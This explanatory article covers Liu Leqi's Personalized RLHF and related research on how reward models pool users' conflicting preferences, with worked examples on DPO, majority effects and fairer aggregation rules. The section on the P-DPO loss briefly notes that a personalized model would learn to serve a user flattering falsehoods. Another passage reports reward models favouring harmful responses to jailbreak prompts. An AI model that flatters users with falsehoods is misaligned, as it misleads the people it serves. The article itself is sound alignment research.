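# Liu Leqi on conflicting user preferences and the limits of one reward model

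## How RLHF turns many people's judgments into one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. In their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write that developers apply RLHF to a model that can already write fluent text and follow instructions, and that it played a central role in InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The usual method merges many people's judgments into a single score for each response. Liu Leqi, an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that this merging misrepresents the users who disagree with the majority.

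Text summarization offers a small example of such a disagreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI study of the method, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reprint a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man asking for tips on his first date, a bicycle ride to the beach. The poster's own summary has 21 words. A summary by one of the trained models has 28, and adds that the date is tomorrow and that the couple will cycle there. Suppose that one user wants summaries as short as possible and another wants the details. They would choose opposite summaries from this pair, and neither would be mistaken. Stiennon and colleagues note that a shorter or a longer summary might be better, depending on how one weighs brevity against coverage. The developer then trains one model on both choices. Liu Leqi's work on RLHF is about what happens to the two choices in that training.

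### Liu Leqi and her work on preferences

Liu Leqi (listed as "Leqi Liu" on university pages) received her PhD in machine learning from Carnegie Mellon University in 2023 under Zachary Lipton. According to her homepage, she was then a postdoc at Princeton until 2024, when she moved to Austin, and since 2025 she has also spent a fifth of her time at Google as a visiting researcher. She works in UT Austin's business school, according to the university's page on her, and runs the HUMAIN Lab there, which studies how to model human preferences and behavior and how to build those models into machine learning systems. She was studying preferences before she worked on language models. Her publication list at dblp, a computer science bibliography, includes a 2021 paper on how people tire of recommendations and a 2023 field test of what recommendation algorithms assume about people's preferences.

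Liu Leqi has published little on conflicting preferences in RLHF, and most of it is one paper, *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Liu, 2024). Its first author is Xinyu Li of Carnegie Mellon. The first version dates from 6 February 2024, and Li and colleagues presented it at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They revised it in July and again on 9 December 2024, and the December version has a fuller method and more experiments. Liu Leqi also gave a talk on the subject on 14 February 2025 at the Babuška Forum, a seminar series at her university. As of late February 2026, the bibliography dblp listed no later paper by her on personalized RLHF. The nearest is a 2025 paper with Hui Yuan and others about a pitfall in the training objectives that developers use to fit models to preferences.

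### From comparisons to scores

RLHF starts from a reference model. Developers usually make one by taking a model that has learned to predict text and training it further on examples of good responses. Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 Reddit posts, counted after filtering, together with the summaries that the posters had written. But examples are expensive to write, and for a quality such as tone there may be no single correct response. Developers collect comparisons mainly because people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to compose an ideal one, as Pangpang Liu and colleagues point out in their survey.

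For each post, the OpenAI team collected summaries from several sources, including the current model, the reference model and the original poster. The team sent pairs of these summaries to paid labelers, who picked the better one in each pair. It released 64,832 of these comparisons as a dataset.

In an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the labelers had rated summaries highly that the researchers did not. So Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers to judge summaries by the researchers' standard rather than their own taste, and monitored how well they did. On a subset of the pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers, who had set the standard, agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

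The next step turns choices into numbers. A reward model is a model that gives each response a score. Developers often build it from the reference model, swapping the final layer for one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952. Under this assumption the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

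$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If the two responses have the same score, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is 50%. If $y_1$ scores 2 points higher, the probability is about 88%.

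Nobody observes the scores directly, so developers fit them. They adjust the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of the following loss over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A comparison adds about 0.13 to the total if the winner scores 2 points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. Correcting scores that contradict someone's choice can therefore reduce the total most.

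Comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every response's score would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by convention, and shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. A reward of 3 has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, so it does not measure how satisfied anyone is.

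### Training the language model on the scores

So far the language model itself has not changed. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under the reference model. Developers now look for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

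The first term is the average score of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for differing from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favors responses that the reference model would rarely give. In practice, the model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the model slightly to make responses that score well after the penalty more likely.

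The penalty is included because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, training can push the language model toward strange responses that the reward model overrates, or toward repeating a single high-scoring reply.

This maximization problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

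$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the probability under the reference model, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the scores count. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two summaries, and one scores 2 points higher. With $\beta = 4$ the optimal model writes the better-scoring summary about 1.6 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 1$ the ratio is about 7, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it is about 55.

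A low $\beta$ also magnifies narrow leads. If 60% of the comparisons favor one of the two summaries, the fitted gap is only about 0.4. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal model writes the favored summary 1.5 times as often as the other, the same ratio as among the raters. At $\beta = 0.1$ it does so about 58 times as often. (These figures are for the exact optimum, which PPO only approximates.)

In the OpenAI experiment, labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had trained only on examples, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that, at 6.7 billion parameters, length explains about a third of the gap in labelers' preference between the model with feedback and the one without. Presumably the labelers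 favored fuller summaries overall.

### DPO: the same target without a reward model

The formula for the optimal model looks like a shortcut past reinforcement learning, but $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and computing it is far too expensive. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

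The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels when one subtracts them. What is left involves only the language model and the reference model, and developers can fit it to the comparisons directly:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for response $y$, that is, how many times likelier the response is under the trained model than under the reference model. This is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The loss is the one from the reward model, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. Each training step makes the winning response more likely and the losing one less likely, and the steps are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Developers no longer need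 a separate reward model, and the language model does not have to generate text during training. That makes DPO much simpler to implement and more stable, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO-based RLHF on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

However, DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the same form of data. Each response still has one score, which is now implicit in the language model.

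### Where the rater's identity drops out

These formulas leave out the person who made the choice. Rafailov and colleagues define a training record as a prompt, a winner and a loser. The records of Stiennon and colleagues have a fourth entry, but it only marks which of the two summaries won. This made sense for their purpose, since every labeler was meant to apply the same researchers' standard and it should not have mattered which labeler answered.

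Preference datasets often record who made each judgment. The released summarization data includes an identifier for the worker behind each comparison, as Li and colleagues note, but standard training doesn't use it. PRISM, a later dataset, records the demographics of 1,500 participants from 75 countries and their own descriptions of what they want from a model. Pangpang Liu and colleagues take the running example of their survey from PRISM. A participant asks who the president of South Africa is and prefers the model that answers Cyril Ramaphosa to the one that answers Jacob Zuma. The survey's notation represents this as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, and omits the participant. The survey lists differences between annotators as an open problem. But a single reward model for the whole user population is still the standard approach, according to *Learning to Summarize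 User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from ICLR 2026.

Who the participant was hardly matters for a question about a president. In the case of the beach post it decides the answer. With identifiers, the two users' choices are two compatible facts: the first user prefers the short summary, and the second prefers the long one. Without them, the dataset has the same post and the same pair twice, with opposite winners. Let $d$ be the score of the short summary minus the score of the long one. The two comparisons together contribute

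$$-\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d)$$

to the loss, and this is smallest at $d = 0$. The fitted reward model gives both summaries the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice, for anyone. It would arrive at the same scores if both users had been indifferent and had tossed a coin, with one toss landing each way. Li and colleagues call the underlying assumption preference uniformity, meaning that every user has the same probability of preferring one response to another, and their alternative, Personalized RLHF, begins by putting the user back into the record.

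## Liu Leqi's case against pooled feedback, and Personalized RLHF

Li and colleagues write preference uniformity, which both a single reward model and ordinary DPO take for granted, as an equation that has to hold for every user $u$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

The left side is the probability for user $u$ alone, and the right side is the probability that the model predicts for every user. Under this assumption, users can still be undecided or inconsistent, but all to the same degree. The two readers of the beach post violate the assumption because they make opposite choices.

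Li and colleagues concede that the assumption may be reasonable when a developer is looking for preferences that users share, such as factuality and safety. They object to it for matters such as style, where users can differ without anyone being mistaken. In practice, a single choice can involve both. If a user picks a summary that is both longer and more accurate than the alternative, the comparison alone does not show which quality led to the choice.

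### Two lemmas about outvoted users

The paper backs the objection with two short mathematical results. Lemma 3.2 concerns what a reward model learns from a split vote. Suppose that ten users compare the same two summaries, and seven prefer the short one. If $d$ is again the score of the short summary minus the score of the long one, the ten comparisons contribute

$$-7\log\sigma(d) - 3\log\sigma(-d)$$

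to the loss. This is smallest where $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, which makes the gap $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. In general, the fitted probability of preferring a response equals that response's share of the votes.

Li and colleagues call this majority voting, but the reward model still reflects the three dissenting votes. It predicts a 70% chance that the short summary is preferred, and the gap between the two scores is smaller than it would be if the vote were unanimous. The majority comes to dominate when the developer optimizes the language model. If the reference model is equally likely to write either summary, the optimal model writes the short one 70% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 84% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. (Li and colleagues train with 0.5 on the summarization data and with 0.1 on their other datasets.) A developer can also skip this training,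 generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, which always favors the majority's choice, even if the vote was 51 to 49.

A high $\beta$ does not solve this problem, however. At $\beta = 1$ the model writes short and long summaries in the same proportions as the votes, but assigns them to users at random. A user gets the preferred kind in $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of cases. A model that always wrote the short summary would raise the average to 70%, but the same three users would never get the kind they prefer. To reach 100%, the model needs information about which user is asking.

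Lemma 3.3 compares the pooled probability with each group's own. If 70% of users prefer $y_1$ with probability 0.9 and the other 30% prefer it with probability 0.2, the pooled probability is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$. This is off by 0.21 for the majority and 0.49 for the minority. With two groups, each group's error is the other group's share multiplied by the difference between their probabilities, which is 0.7 here. The smaller group therefore has the larger error, and that error increases as the majority grows. If the majority made up 90% of users, the error would be 0.63 for the minority and 0.07 for the majority.

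### Where the proofs are too simple

Neither lemma holds as generally as Li and colleagues state it. In the proof of Lemma 3.2, they treat the score gap of each pair as free to take any value. That is correct if labelers compare only two summaries of a post. But if they compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, the comparisons form a cycle, and the gap between A and C has to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If 70% of labelers prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, a reward model that matched both shares would have to predict that 84% prefer A to C, whatever the labelers said about that pair.

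When a pair has only one judgment, the vote is unanimous and the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so no finite gap is the best one. Users who judge such pairs can contradict each other only across different pairs. How the reward model handles these contradictions depends on how the network generalizes, which the lemma doesn't cover.

Lemma 3.3 needs exactly two groups. The first version of the paper includes this condition, but the December version drops it, although the proof still relies on it. With three groups the result can fail. Suppose that 60% of users prefer $y_1$ with probability 0.9, 20% with probability 0.5 and 20% with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is 0.66, which differs from the majority's probability by 0.24 and from the middle group's by only 0.16. The lemma also allows the two groups to be the same size, but their errors are then equal, so its strict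 inequality is false.

These gaps are easy to repair. If more than half of the users share one preference, the group whose preference is farthest from theirs always has a larger error than the majority, however many groups there are. So the lemma's conclusion holds for the users who disagree with the majority most, who are the ones it is meant to cover.

### Pooled feedback as a Borda count

Lemma 3.2 also has a more basic problem, because with three or more responses the majority's favorite can fail to get the highest score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a small penalty on large scores, the fitted scores rank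 the responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another of the responses.

Suppose a post has a short, a medium and a long summary, and 60% of users rank them in that order. The other 40% want some detail but not too much, and rank them medium, long, short. The table gives the share of users who prefer each summary to each alternative.

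| Summary | Over short | Over medium | Over long | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium summary gets the highest score, although 60% of users prefer the short one to either alternative. This isn't obviously a bad compromise, but majority voting would have picked the short summary.

The 60% could still get their way by falsely claiming to prefer the long summary to the medium one. The medium summary's count would then drop to 40%, and the short summary would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude more generally that raters can have an incentive to misstate their preferences to steer the model.

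Comparisons also leave out how much each user cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most students but badly hurts those who need the money. As a made-up example, suppose 80% of users are high-income, and mentioning the grant makes answers 1 point worse for them and 10 points better for low-income students. Mentioning it would improve answers by 1.2 points on average, yet users would vote 80 to 20 against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers correctly by average benefit. They also warn that giving more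 weight to the most intense preferences could itself be dangerous.

Pooling is less harmful when the differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind on every response. The same paper proves that the fitted scores then rank responses by average benefit. A disagreement about length is different because it systematically raises some responses and lowers others.

Even the concession about safety has limits. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful response above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, while the model trained on both halves did so for 25.1%. The raters may all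 have wanted safe chatbots, but they were following different instructions, and the pooled data did not record which instructions applied to each comparison.

Pooled training therefore doesn't always side with the majority or leave every small group worse off, and Liu Leqi's main point doesn't require it to. A single reward model gives one ranking per prompt, so users with opposite rankings cannot all get what they want from it. If each user can get a different response, the developer no longer has to weigh one student's gain against another's annoyance, and the chatbot can mention the Pell Grant to the students who want to hear about it.

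### How Personalized RLHF represents a user

In Personalized RLHF (P-RLHF), each training record also contains information about the user who made the choice. A user model turns this information into a user embedding, a learned set of numbers that represents that user's preferences. Li and colleagues train the user model and the language model together on the same comparisons.

The user model has an explicit and an implicit part. The explicit part uses what users have written about themselves, such as their age, their occupation or what they expect from a chatbot. The implicit part starts with only a user identifier and learns the user's preferences from their choices, including preferences they never stated. Only the implicit part is useful for the summarization data, which contains no self-descriptions.

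For the implicit part, a developer has to decide how the preferences of different users are related. Li and colleagues describe three designs:

- In the uniform design, every user has the same embedding. This is preference uniformity again, and with an empty embedding the method reduces to ordinary RLHF or DPO.
- In the individual design, the embedding is $e_u = e_0 + o_u$. The component $e_0$ is common to all users, and the offset $o_u$ belongs to user $u$ alone.
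- In the cluster design, the embedding is a weighted mix of $K$ vectors that all users share, and only the weights differ from user to user. If each user puts all the weight on one vector, the users fall into $K$ groups.

The individual design is more flexible, but it has to learn each offset from one person's comparisons. The cluster design should need less data per user, since everyone's choices help train the shared vectors. But it can only represent preferences that are mixtures of those vectors, so if a developer sets $K$ too low, the model may treat users with different tastes as if they were alike.

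A language model first turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. To feed the user embedding to the model, Li and colleagues give it the same format as a few tokens (ten, in most of their experiments) and place it in front of the prompt. The model processes it like extra words at the start of the text, though its values are learned in training and don't correspond to actual words. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model they use for summarization, represents each token as 4,096 numbers, so ten tokens take about 41,000 numbers per user, far fewer than a separate copy of the model would need.

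### The P-DPO loss and new users

P-DPO is the version of the framework built on DPO. Let $\rho_u(y)$ be the ratio $\pi(y \mid x,u)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which compares the trained model, with user $u$'s embedding in front of the prompt, to the reference model without one. Let $\rho_0(y)$ be the same ratio with a generic embedding in place of the user's own. The loss for one comparison is

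$$-\alpha \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_u(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_u(y_l)\big) - (1-\alpha) \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_0(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_0(y_l)\big)$$

Each comparison thus counts twice, once as the choice of a particular user, with weight $\alpha$, and once as the choice of an unspecified user, with weight $1-\alpha$. If users have also described themselves in writing, the model uses that text both times. Li and colleagues mostly set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

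The two users of the beach post show what the user-specific part adds. With pooled feedback, their two comparisons add at least about 1.39 to the loss. With separate embeddings, the model can score the short summary 2 points higher for one user and the long one 2 points higher for the other. The user-specific losses then total only about 0.25 before weighting. The generic part still adds at least about 1.39, because it still pools the two conflicting comparisons.

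The generic part is for people whose comparisons are not in the training data. The model has no embedding for them, so it uses the generic one, which is $e_0$ in the individual design. When Li and colleagues removed the generic part by setting $\alpha$ to 1, accuracy for new users fluctuated during training. But apart from its weight, the generic part is ordinary DPO on pooled feedback, so a new user whose tastes conflict with the majority's has much the same problem as under standard RLHF. Personalization only begins once the model has some of that user's choices or a self-description.

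Li and colleagues suggest reading $e_0$ as what users have in common on topics like factuality and safety. That reading fits their concession, but the loss doesn't enforce it. The offset $o_u$ can cancel any part of $e_0$, and if a user keeps choosing flattering falsehoods over the truth, P-DPO treats that as another preference to learn. Through $\beta$, the loss somewhat limits how far the personalized model moves from the reference model, but it does so equally for harmless and harmful tastes.

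According to Li and colleagues, the approach has two practical advantages. Users don't have to spell out their preferences, and developers don't have to define in advance how users may differ, which is difficult when preferences depend on the content. Developers also don't need a separate model for each user, since everyone shares one language model and only the embeddings differ. Li and colleagues suggest uses such as adapting teaching material to each student, and fitting summary reports to the priorities of doctors and other medical staff to reduce their paperwork. Their experiments cover Reddit summaries and general chatbot conversations, and test neither of these uses.

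### Margins, and users who change

In her talk at the Babuška Forum, Liu Leqi criticized both preference uniformity and the loss itself. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), of which she is the senior author, shows that losses like DPO's specify only the margin between the winning and the losing response. Training can therefore make both responses more likely, even if the losing one is unsafe, or both less likely, even if the winning one is ideal. Both parts of the P-DPO loss depend on such margins, so P-DPO presumably has the same weakness.

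Liu Leqi has also written about how users change, partly because of the systems they use, a problem that bears more directly on personalization. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a position paper she wrote with three co-authors, calls for formal interaction models, which are mathematical models in which a system's output changes the user and the user's behavior in turn changes the system. In one example, a viewer's attention span halves at each step and recovers according to the quality of the last video, and watch time depends on both. A recommender that learned only from watch time could mistake a tired viewer for one who dislikes the topic.

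Dean and colleagues' main example is content recommendation. Many recommender systems learn an embedding for each viewer's preferences, and they object that these systems treat the embeddings as fixed and ignore how recommendations shape the viewer. They list echo chambers, polarization and manipulation among the concerns about personalized recommendation that motivate research on the subject. They also cite Liu Leqi's 2023 field test, which contradicted the common assumption that a person's enjoyment of an item follows a fixed distribution. They expect that interaction models will be needed for language models too in the coming years.

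A P-RLHF user embedding resembles the viewer embeddings that this paper criticizes. It summarizes a user's past choices, and nothing in the method represents how the model's responses might change later choices. If a chatbot's short answers gradually made a user impatient with long ones, the user's later comparisons would record that impatience as a preference, and further training would fit the embedding to it. The HUMAIN Lab lists P-RLHF and the work on mutual influence as separate lines of research, and they have stayed largely separate in print. Li and colleagues hardly discuss the risks of personalization. The first version of their paper cites a taxonomy of those risks by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, but as support for the view that models should adapt to each user.

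## Other answers to conflicting preferences, and objections to personalization

Instead of personalizing, a developer who accepts Liu Leqi's diagnosis can keep one model for everyone and combine the conflicting preferences by a fairer rule.

### One model with a fairer rule

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, also argue that a single reward model neglects users in the minority. They still want a single language model, so they train it to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst.

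Their method first sorts the raters into groups. It fits several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats this until the groups settle. It then trains the language model. Before each update, it finds which group's reward model gives the current responses the lowest average score, and the update raises that score. As in P-RLHF, the developer has to know who made each comparison during training, but the finished model can be used without identifying the user.

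In a small test, 80% of simulated raters wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This is an easy case, because a review can be both, and neither group minded what the other wanted. In a harder test, GPT-4 simulated users with opposite tastes, for example about how much expertise an answer should assume. With ten raters in the larger group for every one in the smaller, ordinary RLHF beat the starting model 55% of the time by the larger group's standard and 45% by the smaller group's. MaxMin-RLHF reached 57.5% and 60%, but Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained it on evenly split raters. Ordinary RLHF with an even split reached 56% and 52%, so MaxMin-RLHF's gain is smaller in this fairer comparison.

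When two groups want opposite things, the worst-off rule can only divide the model's responses between them. In the earlier example, where users split 70–30 over short and long summaries, the model would write each kind half the time, ignoring the penalty for departing from the reference model. Every user would then be satisfied half the time. The result would be the same if the smaller group made up 1% of users. Li and colleagues write that methods that even out performance between groups do not personalize the model.

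Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study both routes, and cite Li and colleagues' paper for the first. For the second, they estimate each person's reward $r_i$ and combine the rewards of $N$ people into one:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, it becomes the lowest reward, as in the worst-off rule. The developer can choose any value of $\alpha$ in between.

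Labelers can also manipulate rules that protect the worst-off, as Park and colleagues show with an example. Labelers state how strongly they favor each of two answers, and the rule takes the lowest figure each answer receives and rescales the two figures to add up to 100%. One labeler favors the first answer by 60 to 40, and all the others favor the second by 80 to 20. If everyone is honest, the first answer gets a third of the weight. If the lone labeler claims to favor it by about 87 to 13, it gets the 60% that labeler wanted, however many others disagree. Park and colleagues propose charging each labeler for the harm their report does to everyone else, measured by how much farther it moves the result from the others' stated opinions. They prove that honesty is then each labeler's best policy, provided that the developer combines the reports by the matching rule. They suggest that a government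 could collect the charge as a tax, or that a company could deduct it from labelers' pay. Personalization has less need for such safeguards, because a user who misleads P-RLHF mostly gets a model fitted to the wrong tastes, although false reports still affect the generic embedding that new users receive.

### What one model can achieve

The worst-off rule also depends on the levels of the groups' scores, but comparisons fix only the gaps between them, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Suppose one group scores the short summary 2 and the long one 0, while another scores them 5 and 6. The first group is worse off with either summary, so the rule picks the short one, which that group prefers. Adding 10 to both of the first group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes the second group worse off, so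 the rule picks the long summary. The average favors the short summary by half a point in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this problem, and they take the plain average as the natural choice.

This doesn't refute the worst-off rule. A developer could set the zero point by convention, for instance at the average score of the reference model's responses, and then compare each group's gains. But choosing that convention is a judgment about fairness, which the developer can't derive from the preference comparisons.

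Nobody can reliably learn the average from anonymous comparisons, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown for a simpler case. What DPO learns instead depends partly on which responses the developer happened to compare. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys and found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking in 306 of them.

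A developer who knows which pairs of comparisons came from the same person can partly correct DPO. If every type of user judges every pair of responses, an exact method exists that uses only the unanimous votes. Suppose one type scores a response 2 points above its rival and another scores it 1 point below. Both types choose it in about 24% of cases, and both reject it in about 9%. The ratio between these figures is $e^{2-1}$, or about 2.7. Its logarithm is the sum of the two gaps, which gives their average. The method discards the other two-thirds of cases, in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no DPO-like loss that reaches the right answer can use these split votes.

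Their practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type of user, average the scores and relabel the data with the averages. This approach also starts by learning what different users want, and differs from Liu Leqi's only in merging those preferences afterward.

How much average satisfaction does a developer lose by working from anonymous comparisons? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by "distortion", the best achievable average satisfaction divided by what a method achieves in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. They assume that each user's satisfaction lies between 0 and 1, and that the user prefers a response that is better by $d$ with probability $\sigma(sd)$, where $s$ describes how reliably choices follow satisfaction. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

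$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

For $s = 5$ the bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than roughly 40% of the achievable average. The distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about twice the bound when $s$ is large, and much worse when training must keep the model close to the reference model.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback attains the bound. It looks for a model whose responses win at least half the votes, on average, against those of any rival model. But a better guarantee for the average does not protect minority users. In the earlier example with three summaries, 60% of users preferred the short one to either alternative, so a model trained with Nash learning without a penalty would always write the short one. Ordinary RLHF, by contrast, gave the medium one the highest score.

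Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list that the developer draws up in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their method lets the model respond differently to members of different groups, which is already a coarse form of personalization. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, it had a distortion of 1.08 for the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. P-RLHF needs no list of groups because it learns from users' choices how they differ.

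Some outputs have to be the same for everyone. A landlord and a tenant who ask how much notice their contract requires need the same answer, and a city has to tell every resident the same parking rules. Shirali and colleagues also mention cases where a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and cases where the type of user is unknown. Li and colleagues' concession about factuality and safety covers much of this. Under that concession, a model can still personalize the wording of its answer, as long as the notice period stays the same.

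### Three kinds of pluralism

Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people whose values differ, offers a wider set of goals. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three. Suppose a parent asks whether a 12-year-old should have a smartphone.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. The model would explain that some parents allow a phone so that the child can keep in touch with friends, that others wait because phones are distracting, and that a phone without internet access is a compromise. A steerable model answers from a given perspective. For a parent who puts a child's independence first, it might recommend the phone and suggest how to introduce it. A distributional model gives each answer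 as often as some population does. If 60% of parents in a country would say no, 60% of the model's answers would be no.

Each goal suits different uses. Overton pluralism fits advice, but it requires long responses, and someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. A careless choice creates false balance. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but serves individuals poorly, as the earlier example of a model that matched a 70–30 vote showed.

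P-RLHF belongs with the steerable models. Sorensen and colleagues list learned user embeddings among the ways to steer a model, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization in general the same way. The fit is imperfect because Sorensen and colleagues define steering by whether a response faithfully reflects a stated attribute. P-RLHF can infer a perspective that nobody has stated, which leaves nothing to check the response against. They also want developers to rule out some attributes, such as hatefulness, but the P-DPO loss doesn't provide a way to exclude them.

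P-RLHF also leaves out the Overton goal. It would show the parent several views only if the parent's past choices, or the generic embedding, favored such answers. Developers can train a model directly to present a range of views, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do so in a single small model. On a disputed question, an answer that covers several views may serve the parent better than one fitted to what the parent already thinks.

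### Profiles that users can read

Other researchers share Liu Leqi's goal but object to the embedding, because a user can't look at some 41,000 numbers and see that the model has wrongly inferred that they dislike detail. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the ICLR 2026 paper mentioned earlier, trains a model to write a short text about each user, which a reward model then uses to score responses. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) adds that a user can take such a text from one model or task to another. Users can't easily do that with an embedding, because it has meaning only for the model that learned it. The evidence for moving profiles is still limited, because the experiments simulated the moves with existing datasets and nobody had yet tried the system in a real product or on extremely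 long histories.

Li and colleagues' main argument against relying on text is that users often can't spell out what they want. This applies much less to a summary that a model infers from users' choices than to descriptions users write themselves. How much of a person's taste fits into a few sentences is still an empirical question. An embedding may capture a liking for a certain rhythm or tone that no summary mentions. But a user can correct a sentence, and a readable profile makes it easier to notice when the system has inferred something private, such as an illness.

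### Personalization within limits

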